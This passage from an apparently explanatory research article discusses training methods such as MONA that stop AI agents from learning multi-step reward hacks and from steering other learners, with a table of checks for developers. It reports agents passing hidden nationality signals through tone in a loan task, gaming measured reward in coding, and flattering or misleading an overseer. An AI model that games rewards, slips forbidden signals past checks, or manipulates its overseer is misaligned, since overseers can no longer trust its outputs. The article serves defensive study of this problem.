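MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three tasks. In the coding task, it earned less measured reward than ordinary training but did better on hidden tests. In the loan task, it scored lower than the ordinary model, but about as well as possible without using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA, because it would also stop them from finding good strategies that people can't foresee.

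None of these environments contained another learner, and the multi-step strategies depended on the agent's own later actions. The proof suggests that MONA would also remove the incentive to change another learner for the sake of later rewards, but the experiments did not test this. An agent can still gain approval by flattering or misleading the overseer in a single step.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating the approval by passing the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring its decision. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. Approving actions by running a model of the learner forward would probably restore the incentive to steer in the same way. For example, Wu and colleagues' assistant learned from scores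 based on simulated conversations, which could reward influence over the simulated user.

### Checks for a developer

These results suggest four checks on a system that trains with another learner or a learner model. The evidence for them varies:

| Check | Sign of an incentive to steer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where do gradients flow? | The learner's predicted update has a nonzero derivative with respect to the system's parameters, and training uses it | Tested in small games by comparing LOLA with LookAhead |
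| Over how many learner updates does training sum the return? | Any training or selection step counts results from after the learner has changed | Tested in simulations, including Krueger and colleagues' unit tests |
| When does the learner reset? | It keeps its changes while the system collects further reward | Proposal; context swapping is a related method with mixed results |
| What changes if the learner is frozen? | The system learns different behaviour when the learner can't update | Proposal as a test for steering |

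M-FOS would pass the gradient check, so a developer also needs to count learner updates across every stage of development. A model may learn only from immediate rewards while a hyperparameter search, population-based training or a product team selects it for results over several months. Even a count of one doesn't rule out steering, because population-based training produced it when selecting after every step.

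Resetting the learner can remove the incentive to steer it or help the system learn to steer, depending on the timing. The system has nothing to gain from changing the learner if the learner returns to its starting point after each update, before the system collects any more reward. But if the reset comes only after a hundred updates, the system can compare whole learning runs, which is how M-FOS learned to exploit naive learners. When the learners are real people, designers can use such resets only in the simulated part of training.

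To check the effect of freezing, a developer should retrain the system with a frozen learner and compare the results. Running the finished system with a frozen learner could miss the problem, because a strategy such as tit-for-tat follows the same rule whether or not its partner can learn. Farquhar and colleagues made a related comparison in the loan task, using a frozen decision-maker to help distinguish one-step tricks from strategies that required coordination between steps. They were not testing for influence on a separate learner.

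A system that only anticipates change will also behave differently when the change stops, so a difference after freezing doesn't prove steering. A third training run could separate anticipation from steering, though this proposal is also untested. In that run, the learner would repeat a recorded sequence of updates regardless of what the system did, so the system could still predict the learner's changes but not cause them. In the copying game, a LookAhead agent would again move x to 0. A shaper trained by trial and error would also move x to 0, instead of to the value near 0.94 that it finds when agent 2 can respond.
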